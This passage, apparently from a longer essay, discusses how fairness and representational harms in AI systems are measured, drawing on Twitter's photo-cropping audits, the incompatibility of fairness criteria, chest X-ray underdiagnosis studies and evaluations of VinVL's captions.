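Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a test gives the same result when repeated. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a difference that reflects the scoring more than his teaching. This check is harder to apply to commercial vision services because companies change them without notice. Google's service stopped returning "gun" for the photo of a dark-skinned hand within three days, and the different result reflected a change in the system rather than an unreliable test.

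### Evaluating AI as social science

In 2025, Wallach and colleagues extended this approach to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They argue that evaluating these systems is a form of social science, because what evaluators want to assess, such as whether a system demeans people, is as abstract and disputed as democracy or ideology.

They mainly propose keeping two debates apart. The first is about what the harm is, for example whether a true statement about a group can be a stereotype. The second is about whether a particular dataset or set of annotation rules measures the harm as the tester has defined it. Anyone can take part in the first debate, including members of the groups concerned, but the second is hard to follow for people outside machine learning. A tester who goes straight from a vague idea to a dataset settles the first debate without anyone noticing.

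Wallach and colleagues say this happened with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language systems. The tests gave only general definitions of a stereotype, so crowd workers had to decide for themselves whether true generalisations counted. The same question arises for vision systems. Schwemmer and colleagues found that women in Congress got more labels about appearance than men did, and many of those labels were correct. An annotator who thinks only false statements can be stereotypes would find much less wrong with the labels than one who doesn't.

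Wallach and colleagues argue that comparing a system's answers with a labelled dataset, which many people consider sufficient validation, covers only one narrow sense of validity. They add that widely used labels may never have been checked themselves. Gender labels in photo collections, for example, usually record a stranger's impression. Validity also depends on the setting, so a test that works well for a photo album needs new checks before someone uses it for a hospital's image search.

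Wallach and colleagues support their argument with worked examples rather than an experiment. They do not show that tests built their way catch more harm, and they say that better measurements will not necessarily improve how companies build or use AI. Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's checks to language models that grade other systems' output. A tester who used such a model to count demeaning captions would also need to check the model's judgement.

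### When one test is enough

The first premise is not true of everything a tester might look for. Anyone with access to a tagging system's full list of tags can search it for racial slurs, and finding one confirms the problem without a distribution test or a saliency map. Katzman and colleagues themselves say that the purpose of a racial slur is to belittle, so it takes little further argument to show that such a tag is harmful.

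This objection shows that the conclusion is too strong in one direction. A single result can establish a harm when one output is bad regardless of what else the system does, as with the "gorillas" tag on a photo of Black people.

Because a tag list is finite, a search that finds nothing can prove that the list contains none of the words the tester looked for. The system could still demean people with ordinary words such as "costume".

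The objection also has little force for harms that lie in a pattern, because tagging one photo of a woman doctor "nurse" might be an ordinary mistake. *Gender Shades* falls in between. It established on its own that three companies' software misclassified darker-skinned women more often than any other group, because that is almost exactly what it counted. Showing that the software thereby erased these women takes a further argument about what the errors meant. In general, a single test can support a claim close to what it counted, but the further a claim goes beyond that, the more support it needs from elsewhere.

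So the fourth step should be weaker. One result can sometimes establish a harm, but no single result can rule one out.

### How much testing is enough

If every test misses something, a tester never has a reason to stop. A company could put off fixing a flaw by asking for another study, and a critic could dismiss any reassuring result because some other test might have found a problem. Katzman and colleagues give no rule for when to stop testing, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that their checks can take a lot of time.

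Wallach and colleagues write in a footnote that there is no definitive answer to what counts as "sufficiently valid", but that the standard should be higher when the stakes are high. They add that testers should always publish their definition of the harm, how they measured it and how they checked the measurement. This is sensible advice about what to report, but it gives no rule for when to stop testing.

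Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose jobs involved evaluating language systems for representational harms. All of them had decided against using some published test because they doubted its quality or fit. One participant said that after running a test "you end up with a number" and have to work out when it becomes a problem. Some gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. The group is small, few of the people invited agreed to take part, and Harvey and colleagues warn against using the interviews to estimate how common these difficulties are. Still, the interviews suggest that demanding more tests will achieve little unless the results help someone make a decision.

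It would be reasonable to stop testing when no plausible result of a further test would change the decision. If a search finds a slur on the tag list, the developer should delete it, and more testing wouldn't change that. To decide whether to launch a product, the developer needs at least one suitable test for each harm there is reason to expect, on enough photos to detect the lowest rate that would matter. That rate should be lower for a police search tool than for a photo album. Detecting a rate of one photo in 1,000 takes about 3,000 photos, as in the earlier example of an incidence test, and detecting one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

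The rule's weakness is that it covers only the harms a developer expects, while the most embarrassing failures tend to be ones the developer didn't think of or tested for badly.

### Twitter's photo-cropping tool

Twitter had both problems. In 2018 it began using software to crop photos for its timeline, so that more posts fitted on a screen. The software, trained on recordings of people's eye movements, gave each point in a photo a score predicting how likely people were to look there first, and cropped the photo around the point with the highest score.

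The company had tested the tool for bias before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces into one image and recorded which face had the highest-scoring point. They ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. Twitter said its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias.

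In September 2020 users began posting photos in which the tool seemed to favor white faces. The best-known example was a tall image with Barack Obama at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other. Twitter then ran a larger study.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used celebrity photos from Wikidata, which also supplied each person's gender and ethnicity. They sampled one photo from each of two groups, joined the two side by side, and noted which person had the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. An unbiased tool would choose each group half the time. The cropping tool chose women over men about 58% of the time and white people over Black people about 54% of the time. It chose white women over Black women 57% of the time and white men over Black men 52% of the time.

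The number of trials may explain why the first test missed this. If a tool prefers white faces 54% of the time, a test with 200 trials will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. With 10,000 trials, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The two tests also used different photos, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

The result also depended on how Yee and colleagues set up the test. When they scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores, the tool favoured Black men over white men, and its preference for white women over Black women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. One possible reason is that many of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the difference even if true.

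An outside audit by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, found much larger gaps with the same tool. It used photos, taken under controlled conditions, of volunteers who had reported their own race and gender. The team placed the faces at opposite ends of a tall white strip, as in the Obama and McConnell image, and made 500 strips for each pair of groups. The table shows how often the tool chose the first group in each pair.

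| Pair | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White women and Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men and Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women and Black men | 64% | 90% |

Both studies found the same direction of preference in these three pairs, but the sizes differ so much that neither can serve as the tool's bias score. Prabhu and colleagues reported that changing the lighting, the shape of the image or the brightness of the background could radically change the results, and that someone could easily pick a set-up to support whatever story they wanted. This is strong evidence for the second premise, because each version of the test was reasonable but built in assumptions about backgrounds and layouts that affected the result.

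Users had also complained that the tool cropped photos of women to their bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues tested 100 photos of men and 100 of women, all tall enough to be likely to show the whole body, and found that at most three crops in each set missed the head. Those crops were usually centered on something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues collected 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, standing in front of walls covered in logos. The tool cropped 138 of them (41%) to the body, and the rate reached 79% in one album. The two findings are compatible, since both teams concluded that text and logos attract the tool. But a reader who saw only the first would not learn how common the problem was in photos of celebrities at award ceremonies.

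### Harms that a count can't reach

Yee and colleagues had several reasons to think that equal rates would leave much of the harm in place, so they did not conclude that Twitter should adjust the tool until every pair came out at 50%.

The harm a crop does depends on how the photo presents the people in it. Suppose a photo shows one darker-skinned and one lighter-skinned person. If the caption is "software engineers", cropping out the darker-skinned person removes a Black engineer from view. If the caption is "criminals", cropping out the lighter-skinned person leaves only the darker-skinned person labeled a criminal. A test that counts who stays in the picture scores both crops by the same rule, although the darker-skinned person is harmed by being removed in the first case and by being kept in the second.

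People who see a crop also don't know why the software chose it. A photo cropped to a woman's chest because of the number on her shirt looks the same as one cropped there for any other reason, and can reinforce the same attitude to women's bodies. The reason matters to an engineer fixing the problem but does little for the woman in the photo.

Their most basic objection was that the tool depended on every photo having a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, that software can predict. Even a tool that treated every group equally would take the decision away from the person who posted the photo, which resembles the denial of self-identification that Katzman and colleagues describe.

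Yee and colleagues compared several alternatives. The tool could choose randomly among the high-scoring points, which would stop a tiny difference in scores from deciding every crop of the same photo, but users would get unpredictable results. Users could choose the centre of the crop themselves, but they would have to make some effort for each photo. Twitter could also stop cropping, but very long or wide photos would be hard to display.

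Twitter largely stopped using the cropping tool. In October 2020 it promised to rely on the tool less, in March 2021 it began testing uncropped photos on phones, and that May it gave everyone the new display, along with an accurate preview for people writing a post. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) describes cropping as "a decision best made by people". Twitter made its promise more than seven months before it published its measurements, so the complaints and the argument about control probably influenced the decision more than any particular percentage did.

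This case only partly supports the objection that some harms escape computed tests. In August 2021 Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find further problems with the tool. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the winning entry, a perturbation test, showed that the tool favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Others found that it rarely chose people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter's study had missed these problems because it covered only race and gender, but a computed test could find them once somebody thought to check.

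Counting crops would not reveal the lack of control, but anyone who posted a photo could see that the app offered no choice. A tester could ask viewers what a particular crop means to them, but would have to study people as well as the software.

Relying on users to raise problems has limits too. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the contest's openness but noted that Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm, which users could already test from an ordinary account. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) reports that many users helped test the cropping tool for racial bias, but very few followed up a complaint that it cropped men to their heads and women to their chests.

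## Tests that cannot all be passed at once

People who advise combining tests assume that a good system could do well on all of them, and usually one could. For example, a tagging system can leave slurs off its list, recognise female and male doctors equally well, and give a photo the same tags when a tester changes only the colour of a hand. A tool that picked a face at random would have passed both audits of Twitter's cropping tool, even though the audits produced very different percentages.

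Some fairness criteria contradict each other. A criterion is a rule for what counts as a fair result, such as equal error rates for every group. In the earlier portrait example, a system that tags every suit correctly tags men twice as often as women, because more of the men wear suits. If a tester also demands equal tagging rates, the system can comply only by making mistakes. No further test will settle whether correct tags or equal tagging rates matter more.

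### Equal error rates and equally reliable answers

A less obvious conflict arises between criteria that all concern errors. It drew public attention through COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims fitted the data, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why: when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates.

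Her argument starts from a table of four counts and applies to any tool that gives yes-or-no answers. Here is the table for a tool that flags X-rays showing a certain disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) |
| Does not have it | False positives (FP) | True negatives (TN) |

If a group has N patients in total, four rates follow from the counts.

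- Prevalence, p, is the share of the group that has the disease: (TP + FN) / N.
- Positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of sick patients the tool misses: FN / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of healthy patients it flags: FP / (FP + TN).

Three steps connect them.

1. The group has pN sick patients, and the tool finds all but the FNR share of them, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
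2. For every true alarm there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The group has (1 − p)N healthy patients. Dividing FP by that number gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a given PPV and FNR, the false positive rate rises with prevalence. Two groups with the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence must therefore have different false positive rates.

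Suppose a screening tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, and the disease affects 20% of Group A and 10% of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Sick patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Sick patients missed | 40 | 20 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 900 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 40 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 2.2% |

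A healthy person in Group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in Group B. The developer could remove that gap by letting the tool flag more healthy people in Group B, until its false positive rate also reached 5%. The tool would then flag 45 healthy people in Group B alongside the 80 sick ones, and its PPV there would fall to 64%. Or the developer could cut Group A's false positive rate to 2.2% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the tool could then flag only about 71 of Group A's 200 sick patients, and would miss 64% of them instead of 20%.

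Each rate matters most to a different person. A doctor can use the PPV to judge how far to trust a flag. The FPR is a healthy patient's risk of needless worry and further tests, and the FNR is a sick patient's risk of going home untreated.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They wanted a score of 30%, for example, to mean a 30% chance of disease in every group. They also wanted the average score for sick people to be the same in every group, and the average score for healthy people to be the same in every group. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal prevalence or the data allow perfect prediction, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof covers any way of producing scores, including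 human judgement.

If prevalence is equal, a tool can meet all the conditions at once, but it won't necessarily do so. Perfect prediction is rare in practice. Chouldechova's formula allows a slightly wider exception than perfect prediction, because a tool that never raises a false alarm has an FPR of zero in both groups, even if it misses some sick people.

The size of the conflict depends on how much prevalence differs between the groups. If the disease affected 11% of Group A instead of 20%, its false positive rate would be 2.5% against Group B's 2.2%, a gap few people would worry about. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal FNR, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. But this calculation assumes the recorded rates are accurate, and arrests are an imperfect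 record of reoffending.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Doubts about the records are also central to a dispute over models that read chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three US collections totalling about 707,000 images. They studied the label "no finding", which means that the model detected no disease. A positive result therefore means healthy, the reverse of the screening example. A false positive is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy, an error the researchers call underdiagnosis.

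In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the models wrongly cleared sick patients more often if they were women, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. They also wrongly cleared Hispanic women more often than white women. In one of the other collections, the pattern for sex and age was reversed, and the models wrongly cleared men and people over 80 most often, though the over-80 figure was based on only 37 X-rays.

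The pattern changed when the researchers checked how often a "no finding" answer was right. It was right more often for women than for men, and for younger than for older patients. The reason is prevalence. Few young people are sick, so a model can miss many of the sick ones and still be right about most of the people it clears. Judged by this test alone, the models would seem to favour the young.

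Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues knew that they could not satisfy every fairness criterion at once, so they focused on missed diagnoses. They reasoned that a misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake, while a sick patient whom the model labels healthy may wait longer for treatment or get none. They also argued that missing a disease in members of a group is not acceptable just because the disease is rarer in that group.

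*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), a reply by Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, argued that the experiment could not show why the gaps arose, though it did not suggest that the models were fair. The groups differed in age and in how often they were ill, yet the models used one threshold for everybody. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, 7% of X-rays from white women over 40 carried the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those from Black women under 40. Chouldechova's formula implies that a model with equal PPV and FNR for these two groups would label sick patients "no finding" about 3.5 times as often among the younger Black women.

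Bernhardt and colleagues argued that developers can correct for such differences by rebalancing the data or adjusting thresholds. Wrong labels are harder to deal with. Suppose doctors overlooked illness in 10 of every 100 sick patients from one group and recorded them as healthy. A model that copies these mistakes will match the records and appear fair, while a model that spots the illness in those 10 patients will appear to make 10 errors that it doesn't make for other groups. Because the test X-rays came from the same collections as the training X-rays, any bias in the records would affect both. The labels were also noisy. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and for "no finding" in CheXpert it scored only 0.76 against radiologists' own labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

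The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. The 2021 team warned that its labels might carry doctors' biases. It was mainly concerned with the harm to sick patients whom the model clears, which is the same whatever caused the error. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because a new threshold can't correct a wrong label.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) offers some evidence on both points. In CheXpert, the recorded prevalence of an enlarged heart was 18.3% among Black patients, 11.5% among white patients and 12.9% among Asian patients. Disagreement over labels was low and similar across groups, with a somewhat larger difference by age, so the researchers concluded that noisy labels were probably not a major cause of the gaps. Low disagreement is reassuring about random noise, but it is weaker evidence against the systematic mistakes that Bernhardt and colleagues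 had in mind, because readers who make the same mistake will agree with each other.

Differences between groups can also produce gaps in even the best possible model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which fairness criteria such a model would meet under different assumptions. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same on everyone's X-rays, a model that does not use group membership has equal error rates across groups, but the same score corresponds to a higher risk in the group with more disease. If the groups' X-rays differ but any given X-ray implies the same risk for everyone, the best model's scores correspond to the same risk in each group, but its error rates differ.

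A difference in prevalence alone would not give such a model unequal error rates, so something else must have contributed to the gaps found in 2021. Sick patients in different groups may have had different diseases, or the same diseases at different stages. Another possible cause is that models can detect a patient's age, sex and race from X-rays, as the earlier probe of 480 X-rays showed. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about such causes openly and comparing patients who are alike in the relevant ways.

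### Thresholds in the newest studies

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of the threshold explanation. It separates errors in ranking from errors caused by where the shared threshold falls on each group's scores. A model ranks well if it gives sick patients higher scores than healthy ones. The study measures this with the AUROC, the chance that a random X-ray with the disease scores higher than a random one without it. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, the ranking within the group is unaffected, but more of its members, sick and healthy alike, cross the threshold.

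They built 117 models to detect 13 findings and compared race groups within each of two hospitals. No model had a race gap in ranking larger than chance could explain. In MIMIC-CXR, 107 models had a gap in false positive (false alarm) rates that was larger than chance could explain, and the worst-off group typically had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding than the best-off group. In CheXpert, 54 models had such a gap in false positive rates, typically 6 per 100.

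Fewer false alarms often came with more missed illness. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical model gave false alarms on 13 of 100 X-rays for Hispanic patients and 28 for white patients, but it found the disease in only 50 of 100 affected X-rays for Hispanic patients, compared with 70 for white patients. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a study of airflow obstruction, found a similar pattern for Asian patients, who had the disease less often than white patients. The model gave healthy Asian patients fewer false alarms than healthy white patients, but it missed a larger share of those who were sick, and its positive results were less often correct. Someone who tested only for false alarms would have concluded that the model favoured Asian patients.

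The evidence for equal ranking is weaker than the evidence for unequal error rates. In MIMIC-CXR the typical race gap in AUROC was 0.060, and the test could reliably detect only gaps above about 0.082. The threshold doesn't explain all the differences either, since ranking performance differed by age in 64 of the 117 models. The 2021 study had also found some of its highest underdiagnosis rates among patients under 20.

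Lotfinia and colleagues also found two ways a tester can go wrong. When they pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 models showed a race gap in ranking that disappeared within each hospital, because the hospitals served different mixes of patients. When they shuffled the race labels so that no real gap existed, a test that counted each X-ray as independent still gave a statistically significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time. Many patients had several X-rays, and resampling whole patients brought that rate down to 5%.

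Training on racially balanced data did not remove the gaps in their experiments, so they suggest examining thresholds before retraining a model, though they did not try this. Separate thresholds could give two groups the same FPR and FNR if the model ranks both equally well. But as the worked example shows, if prevalence differs, the PPV will differ too, and doctors will have reason to trust a flag less for one group than for the other. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also raised practical objections. The tool would need to know each patient's group, small groups give unreliable thresholds, and people do not always report their race consistently.

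Lowering a threshold to catch more findings also creates more alerts to review. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues left a model's scores unchanged and lowered only the thresholds for rare findings. On one collection, the model's miss rate for rare findings fell from 47% to 27%, while rare-finding alerts rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. The test set had only 56 rare findings, so the percentages are rough. On the much larger MIMIC-CXR, the same change cut the miss rate for the worst-served race group only from 94.5% to 88.0%. Pham and colleagues call the threshold a clinical policy choice, which seems right, since someone has to decide how many extra alerts are worth one more diagnosis.

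A more accurate model doesn't remove the need for that decision. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adapting the same pre-trained model, using test data rebalanced across groups. The most accurate version narrowed the gaps for some diseases and widened them for others. The versions that encoded race most strongly did not have the largest gaps, which is another reason not to treat a probe's result as proof of unequal treatment.

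### When reducing one harm adds to another

Remedies for different kinds of representational harm can also conflict, though no theorem is involved. Katzman and colleagues start with reifying, which means treating a group's boundaries as natural and visible. The obvious remedy is to delete tags such as "woman" or "Black", which also leaves people unmarked and can protect them from surveillance, violence or losing a job. But the obvious remedy for erasing a group is to include those tags and apply them correctly, because naming a group can bring recognition of injustices it has suffered. A tester who counts identity tags as reifying and their absence as erasing will find fault with every possible tag list.

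A developer who worries that the software will mislabel religious dress as "costume" could remove every tag for religious objects and clothing. That would prevent some insults, but the software would also no longer recognise a menorah. Content filters can have a similar effect. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

Equal tag distributions can hide real differences in people's lives. Suppose a news archive has 200 photos of Black people, 40 of them taken at protests, and 200 of white people, 10 of them taken at protests. A system that tags every protest correctly will use the tag four times as often for Black people. To equalise the rates at 5%, it would have to drop the correct tag from 30 photos of Black protesters. Katzman and colleagues regard this as a form of erasure, because it denies that group membership shapes what happens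 to people. But a gap in the tags "athlete" or "angry" might reflect a stereotype. Someone has to look at the photos to tell whether it does, because the distribution alone doesn't show this.

Developers can often decide which harm to accept by considering how people will use the system. On a social media site, most people can see the photo, so they lose little if a tag is missing, while an insulting tag may reach thousands of strangers. A developer there might reasonably remove risky tags. A blind person, however, may have only the description, and will miss what sighted people can see if it leaves out a hijab or a wheelchair. Katzman and colleagues suggest that developers of tags for blind and low-vision users might therefore judge erasing groups to be worse than sometimes applying a wrong tag.

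These conflicts are less rigid than the one among error rates, because a change of design can sometimes avoid them. For instance, a site that lets people describe themselves in their own photos could name groups without guessing from appearance, though this would not help with photos of strangers or old archives. By contrast, a disease-detection tool that finds some cases and raises some false alarms cannot have equal PPV, FNR and FPR for two groups with different prevalence, however it is designed.

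### Reporting a criterion that the system fails

A system may therefore fail one criterion because it meets another, and evaluators have to state which one matters for the system's use, preferably choosing it before they see the results. For an X-ray tool that decides whose images a radiologist reads first, equal false negative rates have the strongest case, because a sick patient at the back of the queue is harmed most. If a flag leads straight to an invasive procedure, false alarms deserve more weight. Either way, the report should give each group's prevalence, PPV, FNR and FPR, so that readers who would have chosen a different criterion can see what was given up.

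The incompatibility result does not excuse every gap. Two groups with different prevalence can have equal false positive and false negative rates, although their PPVs then have to differ. So if a tool gives one group more false alarms, misses more of its sick members and also has a lower PPV for that group, prevalence alone does not force that outcome. The images may be harder to read for that group, the labels may be wrong, or the model may be worse, and the developer needs to find out which.

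## One captioning system measured several ways

Fairness tests can also disagree because they measure different parts of what a system does. For example, Wang and colleagues' captioning study applied many techniques to the same captions from VinVL, a system that then held the top score on many tasks, including captioning COCO photos. The researchers wanted to develop ways of measuring harm rather than to audit VinVL, and captioning has changed a great deal since 2022, so their results are useful as a demonstration of method but are poor evidence about current systems.

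Their paper describes four techniques for measuring stereotyping and four for measuring demeaning, and covers three other harms in a supplement. All of them concern harm to the people pictured, not to the blind and low-vision people who might rely on the captions.

### Four descriptions of each photo

VinVL combines a vision model and a language model. The vision model produces labels for the photo, such as "woman" and "tie", along with a numerical description of the image. The language model uses both to write a one-sentence caption.

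Wang and colleagues ran VinVL on 17,360 photos from COCO and 14,560 images from Conceptual Captions, a collection gathered from web pages. Crowd workers wrote five captions for each COCO photo and were told to describe all the important parts of the scene. Conceptual Captions has one caption per image, which its makers took from the alt text, the description a web page attaches to a picture. They had used software to discard images with profane or pornographic alt text.

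Each photo therefore had up to four descriptions, which the researchers call stages: human labels, VinVL's labels, human captions and VinVL's captions. Only COCO has human labels, which aim to cover everything in the picture. Any stage can serve as "ground truth", the reference for judging another stage, and comparing against different references helps locate the stage where a harm entered.

| VinVL's captions compared with | Possible source of a harm | Ruled out |
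|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The human captions, or VinVL as a whole | Neither |
| VinVL's own labels | The human captions, or the language model | The vision model |
| Human captions | VinVL as a whole | The human captions |

Suppose VinVL's captions mention men's ties more often than women's. If its labels include ties for both, the vision model detected them, and the omission came from the language model or the human captions it learned from. If people mention women's ties as often as men's, the human captions are not the source. This reasoning works only if the reference captions are accurate, and some human captions in both collections are poor.

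Comparing a list of labels with a sentence also requires a common format. The researchers used software to break each caption into objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. They then matched each word to its most common meaning in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and arranges them from general to specific. This sometimes gives the wrong meaning. For example, the most common meaning of "controller" in WordNet is an accountant, but in captions it often means part of a video game console.

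The conversion also discards the wording, which can hide a difference between groups. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky compared the captions that six earlier systems wrote for COCO photos of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. On CIDEr, a score that rewards matching the phrases in human captions, four of the systems scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on photos of lighter-skinned people. One of the four was Oscar, the basis for VinVL's design. A score that compares objects, attributes and relationships showed no noticeable gap for any system. The techniques applied to VinVL used the same kind of comparison, so they would probably have missed a difference in phrasing too.

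Zhao and colleagues also supplied the appearance-based group labels, which cover 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photos. Three crowd workers judged each person. The main person was darker-skinned in only 1,096 of the photos, about 7%, and was a darker-skinned woman in only 226. These small numbers limit any result about skin tone.

### Words that don't belong

One technique for measuring stereotyping looks for words in a caption that the picture doesn't support, since a stereotype is one possible source of them. Wang and colleagues counted three kinds of error: a word for something no photo can show, such as a person's mood or occupation; a word that is too specific, such as "apple" where the human label is only "fruit"; and a hallucination, which is a word for a visible thing that isn't in the photo.

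By this count, 11,328 of VinVL's COCO captions (65%) contained at least one such word. Of these cases, 68% involved hallucinations, 23% things that a photo can't show, and 9% words that were too specific. For Conceptual Captions, the share with at least one such word was 79% (11,539 captions).

The researchers describe both figures as overinclusive upper bounds. People who label photos leave objects out, so VinVL can name an object correctly and still be marked wrong. WordNet also classifies "street" as a kind of "road" and "couple" as a kind of "group", so a caption with the more specific word counts as an error even though most people would accept it.

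The 79% is weaker evidence than the 65%, because the reference for Conceptual Captions was a single human caption. In one example, the human caption described a father and son on a horse, and VinVL's caption described a horse and cart on the road. "Cart" and "road" are missing from the human caption, so they would count as errors even if the photo showed both. The method also misses any hallucination that appears in both captions. The gap between 65% and 79% therefore doesn't show that VinVL stereotypes people more in web images.

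To find likely stereotypes among thousands of captions, the researchers scored each word by how closely its meaning is linked to a social group:

score = P(group and word) − P(group) × P(word)

Each P is the share of photos with that feature. The score is zero if the word is equally common in every group, and the researchers used each word's highest score across the groups. Suppose women are the main person in half of the photos and babies appear in 4%. If 3% of the photos show a woman with a baby, the score is 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.01. If apples also appear in 4% of the photos but only 2.1% show a woman with an apple, the score is 0.001. The researchers discarded words scoring below 0.005, so they would keep "baby" and drop "apple". They ranked the remaining errors by how often VinVL wrongly used each word, because a repeated mistake is more likely to reflect a stereotype than a mistake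 made once.

This filter excludes any word that appears in fewer than one photo in 200, however strongly the word is linked to a group, because the score can never be higher than P(word). The researchers' example of a stereotyped error is a caption that wrongly mentions a gun in a photo of a Black person. If guns are rare in the photos, the filter would discard that error, although one of the techniques for measuring demeaning is designed to detect it directly.

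Some of the errors near the top of the ranking do look like stereotypes. VinVL's captions gave a beer to a man looking at his phone, a bottle of wine to a woman holding a hair dryer, and a bikini to a surfer whose clothing the photo doesn't show. These are selected examples, and finding out how common such errors are would require reading the other captions. The link between errors and harm is also uncertain. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes* (Wang, Bai, et al., 2025) surveyed people about gender stereotypes in image search and found that some errors do not reflect stereotypes and that errors are not equally harmful.

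### Objects left out

Wang and colleagues also ran a four-step test of whether VinVL's captions mention different true things for different groups, as Schwemmer and colleagues found in tags for women and men in Congress.

1. They took the 500 most common kinds of object. For each kind, they selected the COCO photos that contained it, according to the human labels, and that also showed a person from one of the two groups they were comparing.
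2. They recorded whether VinVL's caption mentioned the object.
3. They split the photos at random 1,000 times. On 70% of the photos in each split, they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It predicted whether the caption mentioned the object from the size and position of all the common objects, plus the person's group.
4. They kept the objects for which the 95% confidence interval for the effect of group did not include zero.

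A caption is more likely to mention something large and central. After allowing for size and position, 23 kinds of object still differed by gender and 20 by skin tone.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. An object with no real difference would pass the last step about one time in 20, so about 25 of 500 such objects would pass by chance. The researchers tested fewer than 500 because they left out objects that captions almost always or almost never mentioned, but they don't appear to have corrected for the number of tests. The 1,000 splits also reuse the same photos, which can make the intervals too narrow.

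The individual objects are more informative. When the human labels included a tie, VinVL mentioned it in 32% of photos where the main person was a man and 8% where the main person was a woman. For dresses, the figures were zero for men and 6% for women. In the examples the researchers show, the dresses in the men's photos belong to people in the background, so leaving them out seems reasonable. The ties belong to the main person in both men's and women's photos, so that difference is much harder to excuse. The researchers say they can't be sure that stereotypes explain it. Checking whether human-written captions also omit women's ties would help to show where the difference came from.

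### Insulting words

The simplest technique for measuring demeaning captions is an incidence test, which searches captions for words on two lists, one of offensive nouns and one of judgemental adjectives. Many words have several meanings, so the researchers made three counts. The lower bound includes a word only if all its meanings are on a list, the estimate includes it if its most common meaning is, and the upper bound includes it if any meaning is. For example, if the lists include the insulting sense of "cow", a caption about a field of cows adds to the upper bound but not to the estimate.

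| Captions | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL, COCO | 0 | 0 | 977 |
| People, COCO | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| VinVL, Conceptual Captions | 7 | 28 | 613 |
| People, probably Conceptual Captions | 11 | 37 | 662 |

The last row is labelled "probably" because the paper attributes both human figures to COCO. That must be a mistake, since the paper's next sentence compares VinVL with people on both datasets, but that comparison only implies which figure belongs to which dataset.

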